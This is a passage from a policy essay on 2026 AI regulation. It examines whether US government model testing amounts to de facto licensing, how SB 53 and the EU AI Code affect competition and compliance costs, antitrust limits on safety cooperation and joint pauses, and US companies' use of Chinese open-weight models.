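The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the argument at greater length. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when it can be released to the public, which are the main decisions a licensing authority makes. Conner accepts that OpenAI agreed to the government's request, but argues that the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The export controls are now an "implicit threat" to every developer, even if officials never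 mention them.

Some people with quite different politics agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, calls the testing programme an involuntary system of approval before release. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from the GPT-5.6 delay that the government had not merely singled out Anthropic.

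The government maintains that the framework is voluntary. Its fact sheet says that officials are working "hand-in-hand" with industry and are not "picking winners and losers". This position has a reasonable legal basis, because the order's ban on licensing applies only to the section that creates the framework, and the Commerce Department acted under separate powers. Both interventions took place before officials finished the framework in August, so they don't show how it works, though they do show that the government could delay a release without the framework.

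The case for calling this licensing is therefore strong for June and July but harder to judge for later releases. The government could help settle this by publishing the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. It sued four federal offices on 1 September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to Conner, the administration had still not released the framework by mid-October. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the classified tests could help hackers, but that does not explain why the public cannot know which companies take part or what happens to one that declines.

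Other critics want more compulsion, provided it has a legal basis. One article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, says the order creates a useful test of dangerous hacking abilities but undermines it by leaving the review optional. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Anthropic arbitrary, but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The article suggests the real motive was the administration's long dispute with the company over military uses of its models. Conner also thinks the dispute gives people reason for distrust, but concedes the action may have been legitimate.

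### Rules without a common minimum

An American developer's framework binds only the company that wrote it, so developers do not have the power over their rivals that trade associations had in 1933. But this also means the public gets no guaranteed minimum standard of safety. Every cotton mill had to pay at least the wage in its code, while two AI developers can obey SB 53 with very different standards for the same danger.

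SB 53 could bring the frameworks closer together because it requires each large developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports on how to implement such frameworks, and its member companies could in time define much of that consensus. This might improve the weakest frameworks. It would also give the leading developers some influence over rules that their smaller rivals must follow, though a rival could still explain why its approach differs.

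The federal scheme more closely resembles the President's Reemployment Agreement of 1933, which employers could refuse if they were willing to lose the Blue Eagle. Those employers could read the terms before signing and knew the penalty for refusing. The 1933 Act also gave Roosevelt an express power to license firms, which Congress limited to one year. An AI developer, by contrast, has to guess what officials will do if it refuses, and will probably base its guess on what happened to Anthropic.

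A developer that earns $5 billion a year from its newest models would lose about $260 million in sales if it had to withdraw them for 19 days, as Anthropic did. That is 260 times California's maximum fine for a single violation. Even if the developer thought there was only a 5 per cent chance of this, its expected loss would be $13 million. Waiting two weeks for officials to finish their tests might well seem cheaper, whether or not their request had legal force.

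An unstated threat is also hard to challenge. The administration could not have lawfully created a compulsory licence without a statute, as another article in Just Security argues, and the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But a company that agrees to a request has no order to appeal against. It cannot easily find out whether officials asked the same of its competitors, and a small developer has less chance than OpenAI of getting a quick answer from the White House. Conner proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, on condition that the government discloses each use and the developer can challenge it in court.

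## Whether AI codes keep out competitors

The AI codes contain no quotas or bans on new firms like those in the pencil makers' draft and the steel code. They could still protect established developers by imposing costs and conditions that smaller rivals struggle to meet, but there is little evidence so far that they do. In 2026, Chinese developers that had not signed the EU AI Code won customers in both Europe and the United States. Agreements among the leading developers look like a greater danger to competition.

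### How a code could favour established firms

| Possible barrier | Counter-measure in force | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance costs | Thresholds based on computing power and, in California, revenue | The EU's safety duties can cover a small company with a large model |
| Evaluations that only large firms can run | Lighter reporting for small firms in the EU, and an exception if no outside evaluator is available | Specialist tests cost a small firm as much as a large one |
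| Duties that openly released models cannot meet | Exemptions for free, open-source models | No exemption from the EU's safety duties |
| Buyers who require a signature | Any provider may sign, or prove compliance another way | Private buyers can still insist |

Small firms get the most protection in California. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies because of its $500 million revenue threshold.

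The EU's thresholds depend on the model alone. Under guidelines described in the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must meet the rules on documentation and copyright. The much heavier safety duties start at 10²⁵ operations. A provider above that line can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. A large company can more easily afford the lawyers and tests this would take.

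Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt, raise a harder problem. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can recall such a model or reliably monitor its use after release. Users can also remove its safeguards with a little further training. For these models, the EU AI Code therefore focuses on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on them. This allowed Mistral, which is known for its open models, to sign.

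The think tank interface notes that free and open-source models are exempt from the code's transparency chapter unless they pose systemic risk, while the copyright chapter covers them all. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines on the scope of the obligations*, the legal exemption also covers only models that the provider does not monetise. A start-up that needs income from its open model may therefore lose the exemption. Denying the exemption to the most powerful models is easier to defend, because making a dangerous model free does not make it safer.

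Signing the code could also become a condition of doing business. Perkins Coie's *Delayed EU Code of Practice Provides Compliance Framework for General-Purpose AI Models* warned that the code might become a de facto standard, and Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect smaller fines. A bank choosing between two suppliers might prefer the one that had signed. But small developers can sign too, and several little-known companies have. There is little evidence yet that buyers insist on a signature.

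### What compliance costs

Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, whatever its size.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | California's main duties | EU safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations |
| $501 million | 1% | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations |
| $50 million | 10% | No | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations |

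The cost is a thousand times heavier for the smallest firm than for the largest, but the smallest firm may not have to pay it. In California it would have only a few lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and only if it had trained a model above the threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft of the law, puts the cost of training such a model in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than this firm earns in a year.

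The EU's threshold is ten times lower. At the same price per operation, a training run that reached it would cost less than $10 million, which a start-up with investors could pay. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also cover smaller and smaller companies. EU policymakers were considering a change in 2025, after the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*.

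The few published estimates suggest that $5 million is too high for the American laws. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked leading language models to read a draft of the RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000. Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no reason to choose a method that made compliance look inexpensive. The draft also required outside audits, which the final law does not. But estimates from language models are weak evidence, and the highest estimate for later years was almost six times the lowest.

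*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the EU's rules would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations. It based the estimate on the European Parliament's proposed duties, the strictest then under discussion, and argued for stricter rules than the negotiators were considering. The estimate predates both the final Act and the code, so it does not include the code's requirements for outside evaluators. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, wrote of much larger costs, in the billions of dollars across the economy, but drew on California's privacy rules and other measures that reach far more businesses than the frontier laws do.

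These figures are not any developer's actual spending, and they leave out the cost of delay. If qualified evaluators are scarce, the largest developers will probably book them first, and a start-up with a year's cash left can't easily wait three months for its turn.

Companies' positions on AI codes do not divide neatly by size. The best-known objections to the EU AI Code came from Meta and xAI, neither of which is a struggling newcomer. This evidence misses any company that gave up before launching a model, since it would not have issued a statement. For models already on sale, US government intervention, rather than a code, caused the best-known withdrawal and delay of 2026, which affected Anthropic and OpenAI.

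### Computing costs as the larger barrier

Defenders of the codes can reply that the cost of computing power keeps out far more rivals than the cost of compliance does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) collects estimates of the cost of training a leading model. GPT-4 cost about $41 million. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted about $1 billion for the models of 2024, and the trend pointed to $10 billion for the next generation. A $5 million compliance bill would add 0.5% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

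This reply is convincing for companies that train the largest models from scratch. It is weaker for companies that avoid that expense by training more efficiently or adapting someone else's open model. These companies put the most pressure on the leaders' prices, and a rule that made open release impractical would hurt them no matter how cheap computing became. The treatment of open models therefore probably matters more to competition than the cost of writing a safety framework.

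More competition does not always improve safety either. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci used a theoretical model and found that rivalry can push firms to release AI too early to be first. It can also make them enter too late, because each waits to learn from the others' experience. A code that slowed the leaders could therefore do some good even if it reduced competition.

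### What competition law allows

Unlike the New Deal codes, the AI codes carry no antitrust exemption. Developers who used a safety meeting to fix prices or divide up customers would be breaking the law in both the United States and the EU.

The law on genuine safety agreements is less clear, and the question became a practical one in 2026. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for industry-led safety standards and more coordination on the pace of development.

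| Agreement between developers | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A shared safety standard | Usually lawful if its benefits to competition outweigh the harm | Usually lawful if the process is open and compliance is voluntary |
| Sharing incident data | Usually lawful on the same test, with an exemption for some cybersecurity information | Usually lawful if the data do not reveal commercial plans |
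| A joint delay of releases | May be illegal whatever its purpose | Lawful only under strict conditions |

American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason". They condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing and limits on output, without considering the justification. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that a statute on joint research guarantees review under the rule of reason and limits damages, but excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, though it is uncertain how much AI safety research that covers.

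In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the official guidelines that had helped companies judge such cases. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wants the new guidelines to explicitly protect cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that legal uncertainty does the most harm by leading firms to abandon projects before they begin, which is plausible but hard to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason.

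A joint pause is the hardest case. Under a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model failed a safety test would stop work on it and notify other developers, which would pause similar models until the danger was under control. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, finds little legal risk if each company decides for itself, because there is then no agreement. But a company that stops alone mostly lets its rivals get ahead. A formal agreement would work better but carry much more legal risk, because a prosecutor could use the same terms that make it effective (notice, verification and penalties for leaving) to prove a conspiracy. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each developer and a common auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay another's product.

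An agreement between competitors may break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* proposes to get around this by having a professional body for AI engineers forbid its members to build unsafe systems. The paper argues that a court might weigh the benefits of such a rule, but not that the court would uphold it. A statute requiring developers to stop at a defined danger level would carry much less legal risk, because developers would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement among themselves.

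EU law leaves more room for a safety justification. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts those that improve products or technology, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to clear an agreement among makers of washing machines to stop producing the least energy-efficient ones. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Developers can therefore hope to defend a joint refusal to sell models with a specific, demonstrated danger, but they should not agree to do no more than the code requires.

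In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) called the tension between competition law and cooperation on AI significant but underexplored. That is still true of joint pauses in Europe, where the Commission has not yet ruled on one.

### Sharing safety findings and sharing prices

Unlike the price lists that firms filed under the New Deal codes, most safety information does not discourage price cuts.

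| Information | Value for safety | Value for collusion |
|---|---|---|
| A method of bypassing safeguards | High, because other models may have the same flaw | Very low |
| A report on an accident or near miss | High | Low, if it omits customers and plans |
| Test results for an unreleased model | High | Moderate, because they show how advanced the model is |
| Planned release dates | Moderate | High |
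| Prices, customers and computing budgets | Almost none | Very high |

Release dates are the difficult item. A developer that knows its rivals will not launch for three months is under less pressure to take risks and has time to test its own model properly. It also has less reason to improve that model or cut its price in the meantime.

The effect of sharing information on competition depends largely on who receives it. Steelmakers sent their price notices to competitors, whereas incident and model reports under the EU AI Code go to the AI Office. The office can warn other companies about a flaw without telling them when a product will launch. Developers that share information with one another could get some of the same protection by using an intermediary that removes names and dates.

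The Frontier Model Forum runs an information-sharing arrangement for its members, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of it are public. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train models on the output of American ones, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The companies have a legitimate interest in catching customers who break their terms of service, but they are also cooperating against rivals, some of which are the cheapest in the market. Exchanging evidence about fraudulent accounts is fairly easy to justify. An agreed list of companies that no member will serve would look much more like a boycott, which American courts usually treat as illegal.

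### Chinese models outside the codes

Companies that stay out of a code can gain an advantage if they avoid its costs. Chinese developers still have to obey the AI Act when they put models on the EU market, but an order to withdraw an open-weight model would not delete copies customers had already downloaded.

European demand for these models has grown. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, attributes this partly to price and partly to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, which showed European companies that they could lose an American supplier overnight. It reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92 per cent when it moved to a DeepSeek model. It also says that Chinese developers lose their say in how the EU's rules develop by staying outside its codes.

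The same models are spreading in the United States. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and an AI assistant, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The figures come from an investigation by two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who published their report on 20 November 2026 and concluded that American developers did not yet offer an open alternative with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility.

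Their report makes 12 recommendations. One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and another would create an American open-weight programme (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Others in Washington had already proposed similar limits. A bipartisan bill introduced in 2025 would stop federal agencies from using AI made by companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party unless they obtained special approval (MeriTalk), and in July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton called for a ban that would include contractors.

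The security case for restricting Chinese models is serious. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release generally. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. But hackers could still use the model if federal contractors were banned from using it. The risk of hidden flaws in government systems is a stronger reason for such a ban. The committees also accept that running a Chinese model on American servers, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

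The proposed bar would restrict competition more bluntly than anything in the AI codes. It depends on where a model comes from rather than how it performs in a test, so a Chinese developer could not qualify by making its model safer. American developers would face fewer rivals for government business. A small contractor that had built its product on Qwen would have to rebuild it, perhaps on a more expensive American model. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes experts who call the investigation political and say it would raise costs for American companies. The newspaper is hardly neutral, but the point about costs follows from the chairmen's own finding that no American model matches the Chinese ones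 on price and performance. The bar would do much less damage if the American open-weight programme came first.

The Trump administration has discussed a milder option, requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) described this as a way to discourage the use of those models without new restrictions. The disclosure would work like the Blue Eagle in reverse, because customers would use it to identify companies to avoid.

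Either measure would be hard to enforce. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product without disclosing its origin. Federal agencies had a similar problem in 1934, when they refused to deal with Henry Ford but still bought his cars from a dealer.
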